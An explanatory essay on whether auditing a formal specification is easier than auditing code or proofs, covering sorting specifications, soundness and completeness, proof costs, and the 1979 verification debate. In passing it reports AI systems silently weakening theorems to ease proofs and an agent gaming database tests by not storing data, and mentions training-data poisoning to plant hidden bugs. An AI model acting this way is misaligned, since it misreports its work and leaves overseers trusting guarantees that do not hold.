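# Whether auditing a formal specification is easier than auditing the output

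## What a formal specification is and what auditing one involves

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, chip design, control system or mathematical argument meets an exact description of what it has to do, called a formal specification. Hillel Wayne, in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, dates the first use of theorem provers on programs to the early 1970s and attributes the method's slow spread largely to the labour of writing proofs. That labour is shrinking because AI systems have become much better at producing proofs as well as code, and attention has moved to the specification. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AuXSpec*, call writing specifications a major bottleneck to producing formally correct code at scale.

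The output is the program, design, plan or proof that somebody wants to trust. The formal specification states, in a language with exact mathematical meaning, what the output must satisfy. A proof shows, through a chain of logical steps, that the output satisfies the specification, and a program called a checker accepts the proof only if every step is valid. People often write such proofs in a proof assistant with a built-in checker, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle. Other tools, such as Dafny and Verus, pass much of the work of finding the proof to an automatic solver.

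Verification means showing that the output meets the specification, which a machine can do. A person has to do the validation, which means judging whether the specification expresses what its users want. Wayne gives the example of a programmer who proves that some code sorts a list when the customer wanted a soup delivery service. Auditing a specification or an output means examining it to decide whether to accept it. Formal verification is attractive because a person who has audited the specification need not audit the output as well. How much effort that saves depends on which of the two is easier to audit.

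### A sorting routine

A routine that sorts whole numbers should turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. The obvious requirement is that the result is in ascending order, and Wayne gives a formal version of it. Whenever position i comes before position j in the list, the number at i must be no greater than the number at j:

```
for all positions i, j in result:  if i < j, then result[i] ≤ result[j]
```

This is a postcondition, a requirement on the result. A routine's specification usually also has a precondition, which limits the inputs the routine has to handle. Sorting whole numbers needs no precondition, since any list of them can be sorted.

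A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list satisfies the rule, because an empty list has no pair of positions i, j that could break it. A checker will therefore accept a proof that this program returns a list in ascending order for every possible input. *Specifications in Practice*, a course page on Lean, uses the example to explain why a sorting specification must also require the result to be a rearrangement of the input.

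That condition is easy to get slightly wrong. The tutorial for the verification language F* begins its *Case Study* of quicksort with a natural version, in which a number occurs in the result exactly when it occurs in the input. The tutorial then points out that a routine that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 satisfies this condition, although it has lost a 3. Requiring every number to occur as often in the result as in the input fixes the problem. *Theory Sorting*, Nipkow's collection of sorting algorithms in Isabelle, gets the same effect by requiring the input and result to be equal as multisets, which are collections that count repetitions but ignore order.

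With both conditions in place, the definition on the Lean course page comes to this:

```
CorrectSort(sort)  :=  ∀ xs,  Sorted(sort xs)  ∧  sort xs ~ xs
```

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and ~ means "is a rearrangement of". The program that always returns an empty list now fails on the input 3, 1, 2, because an empty list is not a rearrangement of it. A program that returns its input unchanged also fails, because 3, 1, 2 is not in order.

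The English commentary beside this definition mistakenly gives the empty list as an example of a result that would pass the rearrangement condition alone. The empty list passes only when the input is also empty. The formal definition is correct, so an auditor who read only the commentary would be misinformed about it.

The definitions of `Sorted` and `~` are elsewhere in a library, and the auditor must either read them or trust the names. *Sort*, a chapter of the online textbook series Software Foundations, gives three definitions of "sorted" in Rocq and calls all three reasonable. One of them looks up numbers with a function that returns 0 for any position past the end of the list, so the definition has to be restricted to positions inside the list. If its writer left out that restriction, a difference of a few characters, every number in the list would have to be no greater than the zeros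 past the end, and only lists made up entirely of zeros would count as sorted.

### What the two conditions leave open

Neither condition limits how long the routine takes. A program that tries every ordering of the list until it hits an ascending one is correct by this definition, and for 20 numbers there are about 2.4 quintillion orderings. The routine may not even have to finish. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the classical definition of correctness, under which a program meets its specification if the result is right whenever the program stops, so one that runs forever passes. Many proof assistants close this gap by requiring termination. The omission matters in practice. In *AuXSpec*, AI systems wrote programs for coding problems, and an AI judge rejected 19.6% of those that had passed every test, because they might never stop or were too slow.

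A stable sort keeps items with equal keys in their original order. This makes no difference for bare numbers, because equal numbers are indistinguishable, but it matters for records. Someone who sorts messages by date and then by sender will expect each sender's messages to remain in date order. The postcondition in *specifications for a sorting program*, a set of logic exercises, also leaves stability open, since it allows two records with the same key to come out in either order. Lean's documentation treats the stability of the library's merge sort as a separate theorem from the one that its output is in order.

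The specification also places no limit on memory. *Sort* discusses the time and space that insertion sort uses but states that it will not prove any of these claims.

Some of these omissions are deliberate. The F* tutorial advises specifying only what one needs, and leaving stability out lets the programmer choose from more algorithms. Wayne likewise separates full verification from partial verification, in which one proves only a few properties, such as that a program never crashes. An auditor therefore has to understand what is written and also notice what is missing, with no prompt from the text, and decide whether anyone needs it.

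### Four ways a specification can be wrong

A specification can require something the users do not want. The definition of "sorted" without its range restriction does this, and so does a specification that requires ascending order when the customer wanted the largest number first. The mismatch often comes from ambiguity in ordinary language. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result could be 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number removed, and either reading can be specified formally.

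A specification can omit something the users need, as the first sorting condition did. Lahiri discusses a similar one that GPT-4 wrote for a routine that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and the result to have no repeats. It did not require every shared element to be in the result, so the empty list passes again. GPT-4 had used a one-way implication where it needed a two-way one, an error of a single symbol, and expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong".

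A specification is vacuous if it holds trivially, either because no input can satisfy the precondition or because every result satisfies the postcondition. For example, a sorting specification that required the input list to be both empty and ten numbers long would accept any program. In Dafny, the postcondition `ensures true` is vacuous. Verification does not catch vacuity because, as *SpecRL* (2026) explains, the verifier checks only that the specification allows everything the program does, not that it forbids anything.

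Finally, a specification can assume something untrue of the environment in which the output will run. Lean's theorem that merge sort produces a sorted array assumes that the comparison is transitive (if a comes before b, and b before c, then a comes before c) and that it can rank any two items. Programmers sometimes compare two numbers by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, subtracting −2 billion from 2 billion gives a number too large to represent, which wraps round to a negative one. The comparison therefore treats 2 billion as greater than 0, 0 as greater than −2 billion, and −2 billion as greater than 2 billion. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this comparison, which isn't transitive. The text of the specification contains no error, so an auditor can find the problem only by knowing how the routine's callers behave.

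### Soundness and completeness

Two properties sort most of these errors. Following Lahiri, a specification is sound if it rejects no correct output, and complete if it rejects every incorrect one. In terms of sets, let W be all the pairs of input and result that the users would accept, and S all the pairs that the specification allows. Then

```
sound:     W ⊆ S
complete:  S ⊆ W
```

Ascending order alone is a sound specification of sorting, because every correct result is in ascending order, but it is far from complete. The postcondition `ensures true` allows everything, so it is sound but useless. The definition with the missing range restriction, combined with the rearrangement condition, is complete but badly unsound, because it allows only lists of zeros, and for those only the right answer. A specification with an untrue assumption about the environment can pass both tests, since W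 and S describe the routine under the conditions its specifier imagined.

Nobody can list W in full, so researchers estimate the two properties from examples. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, calls a specification sound for a set of tests if it accepts the expected result of each. He measures completeness by altering the expected results and calculating the share of altered results that the specification rejects. For example, a sorting test might have the input (3, 1, 2), the expected result (1, 2, 3), and the altered results (1, 2), (1, 2, 4) and (1, 3, 2). The ascending-order condition rejects only the last of these, so its completeness score is one third, while the full specification rejects all three.

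Papers define "sound" and "complete" differently. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of programming problems in Lean, calls a specification sound when it admits only correct programs and complete when it admits all correct programs. *VerusEval* does the same, but Lahiri uses the two terms the other way round. *SpecRL* follows Lahiri's usage but measures a specification against the program instead of the user's intent, so a specification that exactly describes a buggy program, including the bug, is both sound and complete.

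### What the machine cannot check

Some defects in specifications can be detected automatically. *VerusEval* uses the Verus verifier to check whether a specification is vacuous, tests it against sample inputs and results, and compares it with a reference. Only 42.3% of the AI-written specifications whose programs had passed verification cleared all three checks. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a failed check may mean only that Verus could not find a proof.

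Searching for vacuous specifications requires only the specification. The other two checks need a reference, or tests, that somebody has already judged to be right. *Sort* points out that you cannot prove you have the right specification, because the requirement is an informal idea in your mind. The chapter quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." It recommends stating the specification in two different ways and proving them equivalent, which catches slips of notation but not misunderstandings. Wang and colleagues did this for every problem in *AuXSpec*, and when experts reviewed 300 of the problems, they found 9 in which both versions could contain the same mistaken reading.

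The specification is one part of what engineers call the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to. For the sorting routine, the trusted base includes the definition of `CorrectSort`, the library definitions behind `Sorted` and `~`, any assumptions such as a transitive comparison, the checker, the compiler that turns the routine into machine code, and the hardware. The size of the trusted base varies greatly between real systems. The proof is not part of it, because the checker rejects a faulty proof. On the Lean course page, the definition of `CorrectSort` takes four lines, the insertion sort takes six, and the proofs, which nobody needs to read, take about sixty.

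### Easier in what sense, and than what

"Easier" can mean that the audit takes less time, that the auditor misses fewer errors, that someone with less expertise can do it, or that it needs repeating less often. An audit can be easier in one of these senses and harder in another. The specification of shared elements takes perhaps a minute to read, yet experts approved it despite its flaw. A programmer may understand the six lines of insertion sort at a glance but not know how to read ∀, so a shorter text can require rarer skills. Even when a specification is slow to read the first time, it may need fewer repeat audits. A programmer can replace insertion sort with a faster algorithm without changing `CorrectSort`, whereas anyone relying on the code has to read the new version from the start. The specification is also not always shorter. In *VERINA*, the median specification is 4 lines and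 the median program is 9, but the longest specification is 62 lines and the longest program is 38.

The answer also depends on what the person would otherwise have done. One alternative is reading the output, which people may do badly. In a small study that Lahiri describes, 15 professional developers judged AI-generated code for benchmark problems correctly 40% of the time. The rate was 84% when a tool called TiCoder first had them approve or reject sample tests.

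Testing is another alternative, though unlike a proof, it covers only the inputs somebody chose. Still, a sorting program that always returns an empty list passes a proof that its output is in ascending order, and a single test with the input 3, 1, 2 exposes it.

The third is to trust the output without reading it, which Lahiri reports is common among developers who use AI systems to write their code. Auditing the specification can't save these developers any time, so its only possible benefit is catching errors that nobody was looking for.

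## The case that checking the specification is easier

The argument for auditing specifications starts from how much work proofs take. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel that had 8,700 lines of C in 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about half a person-day for every line of C. Kleppmann argues that for most software, bugs cost less than proofs would, so developers had no economic reason to write them. He thinks AI systems could take over all the proof writing within a few years. Any invalid proofs they produce will do no harm, because the proof checker will reject them.

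In the newsletter *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, Kleppmann points out that people who generate code with AI and then carefully review it by hand save little time overall. If the AI system proves the code correct, he says, "we wouldn't even need to bother looking at" it. He compares this to how programmers treat compilers, whose machine code hardly anyone reads.

His case is stronger than the analogy suggests in one respect. Most people trust a compiler because of its track record, whereas a proof checker examines a proof about the particular program they will run. But source code determines nearly everything about a program's results, and a specification may determine much less, as the sorting example showed. A programmer who stops reading the source code is relying on the specification to cover everything that matters.

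Events in 2026 mostly support the premise that proofs are getting easier to produce. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in about four days. A comparable proof had taken several months by hand. Anthropic and the company Theorem have since used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, as Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*.

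Models had much less success in a benchmark study. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 up to 50 attempts to prove correct each of their own programs that had passed its tests. The models succeeded on 15% and 19% of the 189 tasks in VERINA, and on one task each out of 153 in a second benchmark, VeriBench. The experiment capped the length of every response, so a higher limit might have produced more proofs.

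### Checking the question

Brando Miranda, a researcher at Stanford, makes a similar argument about mathematics in *Asking the Right Question* (2026). His example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement and a proof too long and intricate for most people to check. If somebody writes both in Lean, Lean's checker verifies the proof, and a person has to confirm only that the Lean statement expresses the theorem. That requires understanding the statement's definitions and assumptions, and Miranda considers it "dramatically cheaper" than checking a proof but not trivial.

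The alternative to checking a specification is to audit proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. In *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026), Miranda discusses QEDBench, a benchmark that measures how well AI systems grade such proofs. Building it took more than 1,000 hours of PhD-level grading, and the AI graders were lenient and rewarded authoritative-looking formatting. Miranda adds that several AI graders can agree and all be wrong, whereas Lean's checker applies fixed rules.

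Some proofs are too long for anyone to audit. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. According to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof. If people don't audit the statement of such a theorem, they are taking the whole result on trust.

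Mathematics is a favourable case for Miranda's argument, because mathematicians had agreed on what Fermat's Last Theorem means long before anyone wrote it in Lean. Most programs have no agreed statement to compare the formal one with. Miranda also warns that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof, presumably because people who see the proof may stop looking for errors.

### Describing the result without the method

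A specification can describe what a program has to achieve and leave out how it does so, which is often the harder part to understand. *Kirk, Scotty, and Spock*, an essay on code review, gives an example in SPARK, a programming language with its own prover. Claude wrote a program that raises a number to a power by repeated squaring, which for a power of 1,000 takes 15 multiplications instead of 1,000. The specification defines powers in the slow, obvious way and requires the fast program to agree:

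```
Power(b, 0) = 1
Power(b, e) = b × Power(b, e − 1)     for e > 0

required:  Fast_Power(b, e) = Power(b, e)
```

The part containing the specification is about a quarter of the code. The essay recommends reading that part and only glancing at the rest, to make sure the agent did not cheat.

Leo de Moura, who created Lean, also recommends using an inefficient but obviously correct program as the specification of an efficient one (*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, 2026). In an example from the slides of his talk *Lean* (2026), he wrote three lines that apply a function to every item in a tree. An AI system responded with 70 lines, made up of an optimized version and a proof that the two versions always give the same result.

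Even the short specification of powers needs a careful reader. A line above it defines the numbers to wrap around at 2⁶⁴, so the specification requires the result of 2 to the power of 64 to be 0. As with sorting, the specification does not limit running time, which only an English comment mentions.

### Covering every input, whoever wrote the program

Amrollahi and colleagues calculate how often a faulty program gets through random tests. If the program fails on a share ε of inputs, then

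```
P(program passes all k tests) = (1 − ε)^k
```

A program that fails on one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests. A proof covers every input that the precondition allows.

People who read code can miss inputs that make it fail. De Moura cites Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that survived two years of code review. Amrollahi and colleagues describe a bug in Java's binary search, which finds an item in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the range to search. The code added two positions to find their midpoint, and in very large arrays the sum was too big for the integer type that stored it. The bug lasted nearly a decade. Someone auditing a specification of binary search would not have needed to think of this problem, because the specification requires only that the search find the item if it is there. An attempt to prove that the code met the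 specification would have failed at the addition, as long as the proof accounted for the limit on integer size.

Amrollahi and colleagues also tried this on known bugs in widely used Python libraries. One was in the code that SymPy, a mathematics library, uses to generate derangements, which are rearrangements that leave no item in its original place. The code compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself, but it passed the library's tests. It provably violates a one-line specification that requires every accepted candidate to differ from the original list at every position.

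The researchers knew about the bug before they wrote the specification, so the case does not show that an auditor would have thought to ask for this property. They also picked their six examples from about twenty attempts. A program that rejected every candidate would also satisfy the line. They acknowledge this and defend it as a deliberate choice to target one bug. They still consider specifications easier to review than tests. Reviewers may disagree about whether a specification captures the right intent, but its literal meaning is fixed, whereas the purpose behind a set of tests is open to interpretation.

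De Moura adds that a specification defines correct behaviour independently of the AI system that produced the code. An attacker who has corrupted the system's training data could study a program's tests and plant a bug that evades them, and de Moura does not think reviewers can reliably find deliberately hidden bugs. The checker applies the same rules whether or not the code is malicious.

This protection depends on the producer not changing the specification. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that AI systems sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. An auditor therefore has to confirm that the checker accepted a proof of the same specification they approved.

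### One audit for many versions

De Moura points out that a verified library, like the sorting routine, can get a new implementation and keep its guarantees, provided that the new version comes with a new proof. Suppose that auditing the specification takes A hours, examining the rest of the trusted base takes T hours, and reviewing the program takes R hours for each of n versions. Auditing the specification is cheaper when

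```
A + T  <  n × R,     that is, when  n > (A + T) / R
```

Suppose A is 30 hours, T is 20 hours and R is 10 hours, so one audit of the specification takes three times as long as one review of the program. The two approaches take the same total time after five versions, and auditing the specification takes less from the sixth onwards. If every version needs a new specification, the left side becomes n × A + T, and auditing the specification always takes longer.

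| Versions | Review every program | One specification throughout | New specification each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours | 50 hours | 50 hours |
| 5 | 50 hours | 50 hours | 170 hours |
| 20 | 200 hours | 50 hours | 620 hours |
| 100 | 1,000 hours | 50 hours | 3,020 hours |

Real projects fall between the last two columns. If a share q of later versions changes the specification and each change requires a full audit, auditing the specification takes less work in the long run only if q × A is less than R. With these numbers, that means fewer than one in three later versions can change the specification.

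The formula overstates the advantage of specifications in one respect, because reviewers usually read only what has changed in a program. If reviewing each later version takes one hour instead of ten, the specification saves time overall only from the 42nd version onward. But reviewers can't read only the changes when an AI system rewrites the whole program, which is the situation that concerns de Moura.

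The formula also leaves out the work of writing the proofs, because Kleppmann expects that work to become small. At seL4's rate, proving a new 1,000-line program correct would take about 500 person-days, more than any audit saving in the table.

Reusing a specification also makes it more important to get it right the first time. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) suggests that proofs could speed up AI coding and discusses lean-zip, a data-compression program in Lean. Its main theorem is that decompressing the compressed data returns the original. The theorem does not depend on the compression method, so it can stay the same while AI agents look for faster methods.

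The theorem also does not require the compressed data to be smaller than the input. A program that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the theorem and run very fast. Lorica describes a similar case, in which an agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data and still passed the tests. Someone who plans to reuse a specification has to look for gaps that the current program doesn't exploit but a later version might.

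### Meaning lost in translation

Kleppmann accepts that reading and writing specifications takes expertise and careful thought. He suggests that AI systems could help by translating between formal and ordinary language, and concedes that subtleties could get lost in translation, but says "this seems like a manageable risk". The nearest he comes to defending that judgement is his remark that writing a specification is vastly easier and quicker than writing a proof by hand, so the remaining difficulty is smaller than the one AI removes. But that comparison doesn't show whether reading a specification is easier than reading code, which is what developers who give up code review need to know.

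De Moura, in *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI*, objects to relying on translations because they add a new source of error exactly where correctness matters most. If someone claims to have proved an important result, he argues, people need to inspect the formal statement, not an AI system's summary of it. He thinks this is realistic because learning to read specifications is much easier than learning to write them, and good tools let readers click through to each definition. Elsewhere, he welcomes AI explanations as a way to make specifications accessible to non-experts. The two positions are compatible as long as the explanations help people read the formal text rather than replace it.

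A paraphrase can easily drop a condition. De Moura's slides describe the lean-zip program as proved correct "for every possible input", but the theorem covers only data smaller than 1,024³ bytes, or about a gigabyte. The AI system that wrote the proof added the limit for convenience. A reader can see the limit in the theorem but not in the paraphrase.

### What would count for and against the view

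If these arguments are right, teams that audit specifications should spend less time on each version they accept than teams that review code, and let through no more errors. In an hour, an auditor should find a larger share of the mistakes in a specification than in the corresponding program. Specifications should change much less often than programs, and few faults in verified software should come from a wrong specification. The case would be weaker if specifications were about as long as the programs they describe, or if people misread them as often as code.

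Early reports from industry are inconclusive. Google DeepMind has verified the compiled encryption code of the messaging app Signal with millions of lines of Lean. Its AI agents flagged only 1% of the codebase for people to review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. That leaves people much less to read, but the agents also helped draft the specifications and chose what people should review.

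Inc. Russia, however, reports that Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found further defects in the verified code with its own tests. The report does not explain whether the specification was at fault.

Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a company that verifies software, report in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and to choosing the right assumptions. Kleppmann predicted the same shift. The shift would weaken his argument only if getting the specification right took people more effort than the code review it replaced.

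## The case that the difficulty moves into the specification

Critics argued in the 1970s that formal verification moves the difficulty of getting software right without reducing it. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made the best-known version of this argument in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), which mainly criticized the proofs. They wrote that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, retell it and use the result, and that nobody would do this with the long, dull proofs that verification needs.

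Moshe Vardi, writing in *Communications of the ACM* in 2021, agreed that proofs need this kind of scrutiny, but noted that with a proof assistant such as Isabelle, people need to scrutinize only the small logical core that checks every proof. That core is the same for all programs, but each program has its own specification, which perhaps only a handful of people ever read. What De Millo and colleagues wrote about specifications has therefore held up better than what they wrote about proofs.

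### From an informal wish to a formal text

Alan Perlis's remark that nobody gets from the informal to the formal by formal means appears in *Sort*. "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs", which he published with Richard De Millo and Richard Lipton in 1979, makes the same point and calls it a "fundamental logical objection to verification". As self-described antiformalists, the three did not themselves object to verification on these grounds.

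The journal printed replies that November as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Allan Pomerantz, a manager in business computing, thanked the three for explaining why he need not look for proofs of his programs. W. D. Maurer, who taught verification at George Washington University, disputed most of the paper but accepted that verification has an informal half that no proof can cover. He added that a specification usually contains more mistakes than there are places where the program departs from it. He expected verified programs to fail by following every instruction to the letter, like a union that works to rule. His example was a program that sends out a cheque for $0.00 because its specification doesn't forbid it.

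*Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) repeated Maurer's answer thirty years later. By then researchers had verified an optimizing compiler and parts of operating systems.

The informal step exists with or without a specification. A programmer who writes code straight after talking to a customer also turns a wish into a formal text, and a reviewer has to compare the code with that wish. Somebody must therefore judge the specification, but it doesn't follow that judging the code would be easier. In Maurer's example, the rule against empty cheques is missing from both the code and the specification. An auditor has to notice the same omission in either, and has less to read if the specification is shorter.

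De Millo and colleagues also claimed that a proof has value only if people derived the specification and the program independently. They pointed out that in practice people consult the specification to repair a failing program, and amend the specification after seeing what the program does. Maurer replied that the mathematical half of the work is still necessary. But this lack of independence matters to an auditor, because a specification adjusted to fit the program may also describe its bugs, and only a comparison with what the users want will reveal them.

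Richard Hill of the market research company A.C. Nielsen wrote in the same batch of letters that wrong specifications had cost him far more than bugs, because fixing them often meant rewriting the system. He argued that neither tests nor proofs could find such mistakes, since the program met its specification, but that users found them very quickly once they had the program.

Hill cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, which spent 40% of their maintenance time on enhancements users had requested and 17% on emergency fixes and routine debugging. This is weak evidence about faulty specifications, because users who ask for something new have not necessarily found a mistake. His remark about how quickly users notice problems is a bigger difficulty for the view that specifications are easier to audit, because it suggests that people recognise wrong behaviour on sight after missing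 it on paper. A defender could answer that users can also try out a specification before anyone builds the program, by looking at the results it allows for sample inputs.

Leslie Lamport's *Letter to the Editor* (1979) compared an unverified program to a conjecture. In a later note on the letter, he complained that De Millo and colleagues had contrasted sensible engineers with only the most naive advocates of verification. Kleppmann's argument is not naive in this way, since he accepts that specifications take expertise and care. The threat to his argument comes from arguments about what specifications of real systems look like.

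### Systems without an agreed specification

De Millo and colleagues contrasted algorithms, whose specifications are short and can stay the same for centuries, with the software that businesses run. The French national railway's payroll used more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for uphill work and one for downhill. Specifications for compilers and operating systems filled volumes, and nobody believed they were complete. Specifications of real systems were often about as large as the systems, and changed daily or even hourly.

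In *Specifications Don't Exist*, Mike Dodds of Galois, a formal methods company, distinguishes expensive verification projects from difficult ones. He imagines aliens who will spare humanity in return for a formally verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler. That would cost a fortune, but people know how to do it because they have already verified another compiler. If the aliens asked for a verified web browser, nobody could start, because nobody can state exactly what a browser is supposed to do. Dodds thinks a precise and coherent specification may be impossible to write for most systems.

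He finds that the most useful specifications tend to have five characteristics:

- They are mathematically clean, which means that fairly simple mathematical ideas are enough to write them.
- They are easy to reason about, so people can understand the system by studying the specification.
- They are encapsulated. A clear boundary separates the system from its surroundings, and the specification describes what happens at the boundary.
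- The system's designers and users broadly agree that it should match the specification.
- They are stable, so small changes to the system leave them mostly intact.

The specification of sorting has all five. Dodds says the specifications of compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers (programs that work out the structure of their input) and microkernels such as seL4 do too. These are also the success stories of formal verification. A compiler, for example, must translate a program into another language without changing its behavior, which is a clear requirement once both languages have exact definitions.

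The list helps explain why the case for auditing specifications looks so strong in the published examples. People verify the systems whose specifications are clean, agreed and stable, which also makes those specifications easy to audit. The examples are therefore weak evidence about how hard it would be to audit a specification of a payroll system or a browser.

Dodds's main example is the PDF format, which ought to be an easy case because it has a well-maintained standard and many programs that read it. Galois spent several years formalizing it for SafeDocs, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, and created a language for describing document formats, DaeDaLus. The team could identify some files in a large collection of PDFs as valid and some as malicious, but could not classify the majority. Users blame the reading program when a file won't open, so every program tries to repair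 faulty files. Each does so slightly differently, so two programs can interpret the same file differently. The finished specification described neither what real PDF readers do nor what the team thought they should do.

The PDF case shows that some systems have no full specification to audit, but not that an existing specification is harder to audit than the code. A defender of auditing specifications can add that reviewing a PDF reader's code is no easier, because a reviewer who finds the code repairing a faulty file in an odd way has no agreed rule to check the repair against.

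This reply is an argument against auditing a program by reading its code, but not against auditing it by trying it. People can open a document and see whether the page looks right even if they can't write down a rule for it. De Millo and colleagues gave a similar example, SYNCHEM, a program for synthesizing organic chemicals. They wrote that it works if it synthesizes the chemical, and that nobody knows how to formalize a better standard. For software like this, trying the output is easier than auditing a specification, though it covers only the cases that somebody tries.

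De Millo and colleagues went too far with another example, reverse Cuthill–McKee, a method for reordering the large tables of numbers that engineers use in calculations. For years it worked better than an older method and nobody could prove why, so they concluded that any program containing it was unverifiable. Edsger Dijkstra had already attacked an earlier version of their paper in *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*, asking how anyone can justify using such algorithms if nobody can formulate their essential properties. A simpler answer in this case is that the reordering affects how much time and memory the later calculation takes, and a specification of the calculation's result does not need to mention either.

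Discussing browsers, Pavel Panchekha, who has written formal specifications of web page layout, argues that a single specification covering everything a program does is unusual, and that most programs have many specifications at different levels. Dodds partly agrees, since he thinks most systems obey some formal specification in their core. They disagree about how much it matters that the rest of the system has none.

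### The client who has not thought about it

Dodds also describes writing specifications with clients. He asks whether the specification should allow some behaviour, and the client has never thought about it. He explains that allowing it would mean permitting another behaviour too. The client doesn't know about that either, and asks how long this will take. Dodds thinks designers and engineers mostly don't have the view of the whole system that a formal specification requires, and mostly don't need it.

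This difficulty affects auditing as well as writing. If an AI system wrote the specification and settled both questions, the client would still have to decide whether it had settled them correctly, and a client who has no opinion on them can't do that by reading the specification more carefully.

The defender replies that the program will do something in that situation whether or not anyone has thought about it. Without a specification, the programmer or the AI system decides what it does, and a code reviewer may never notice the decision. Dodds himself repeats the common claim that writing a specification uncovers most of a system's bugs. A specification can also leave a question open, as the sorting specification does for the order of records with equal keys.

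Dodds would answer that many of these questions aren't worth settling. When he tells clients that their system departs from their written requirements, they often reply that it doesn't matter, or that they changed it six months ago. Informal documents can ignore such cases and still be useful. The disagreement is therefore about when settling these questions is worth the client's time. It is for an operating-system kernel, because an attacker will look for the situation nobody considered, whereas in an internal reporting tool that situation may never arise.

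### Whether a detailed specification is a program

Joshua Turner of the insurer Penn Mutual Life went further in his 1979 letter, arguing that a specification must be encoded in a language a computer can read before a program can be checked against it, and that this encoding is itself another program. If the specification language is about as powerful as the programming language, he argued, the two texts will be about equally long and equally prone to error. The verifier then shows only that the two texts agree, and both may be wrong.

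In their response, De Millo and colleagues asked why one should write the program at all if writing the specification is less error-prone than programming.

Part of the answer is speed. Take a specification that a computer can test results against and that allows at least one result for every input. The following program then meets it:

```
for each possible result, in turn:
    if the specification allows it, return it
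```

The text of this program consists of the specification and a few extra lines. If c is the length of those lines, then

```
length of shortest correct program  ≤  length of specification + c
```

Turner's claim is partly true, because a specification of this kind can't be much shorter than the shortest program that meets it. But people rarely use the shortest program. The sorting program above, for example, would try every ordering of the list and be far too slow. A specification can therefore be far shorter than the program people run, and much of what it leaves out is the code that makes the program fast.

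How much easier a specification is to audit than its program depends on why the program is long. Programs for sorting, computing powers and compressing data need ingenious methods to produce results that are easy to describe. A payroll program for a railway with 3,000 pay rates is long mainly because of those rates, and a specification that omitted any of them would be incomplete. For software that consists mostly of rules, the specification is likely to be about as long as the program and little easier to audit. De Millo and colleagues estimated that more than half the code in production systems handled user interfaces and error messages, which may also consist mostly of rules.

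Gabriella Gonzalez makes the same argument about AI coding in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026). OpenAI published Symphony, a program that manages coding agents, with a prose specification that was meant to let an agent rebuild it in any programming language. Gonzalez found that the specification contained lists of database fields, formulas in prose and a section of pseudocode, and was one sixth as long as OpenAI's implementation. She asked Claude Code to build Symphony from the specification in Haskell. The result had several bugs, and after Claude fixed them, the program still made no progress on a request to create an empty repository.

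One attempt can't show whether Symphony's specification or the coding agent was at fault. The specification also had to settle many details so that an agent could build a program from it, whereas a formal specification used for verification only has to rule out unacceptable programs. Gonzalez's argument shows that writing down every detail in prose is no easier than programming, so it applies to auditing only when the auditor needs every detail specified.

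A specification may be easier to audit than the code even when it is itself a program, as with the slow definition of powers in SPARK.

### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

A proof checker cannot confirm that a theorem describes the software people will run, so auditing a specification takes more work than its length suggests.

Suppose a company asks an AI system to prove in Lean that its Python sorting routine is correct. The AI system first has to represent the routine in Lean, and if the routine is complicated, the system may write a simpler version and prove that correct instead. The specification can then be perfect and the proof valid while the Python still contains a bug, which an auditor who reads only the specification will miss. Engineers can reduce this risk by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the results, or avoid translation by writing the software in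 Lean from the start.

The theorem can also describe only part of a system's surroundings. A theorem about C code may have to describe what the compiler and processor do with it, and one about a reactor controller may have to describe how the reactor's temperature responds. Describing more of the surroundings makes the theorem cover more of what matters, but gives the auditor more to read. Engineers can instead prove a result that holds however the compiler or the reactor behaves, which keeps the text short, but many useful properties depend on particular behaviour.

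These difficulties affect the auditor as well as the person who writes the specification. A defender's best reply is that people who review code make the same assumptions without writing them down. Someone who reads a reactor controller's source code also relies on the compiler, the processor and some idea of how the reactor behaves. The list is longer for a specification only because the assumptions are written down. This reply does not cover the simplified copy, because a reviewer of the Python reads the code that will run.

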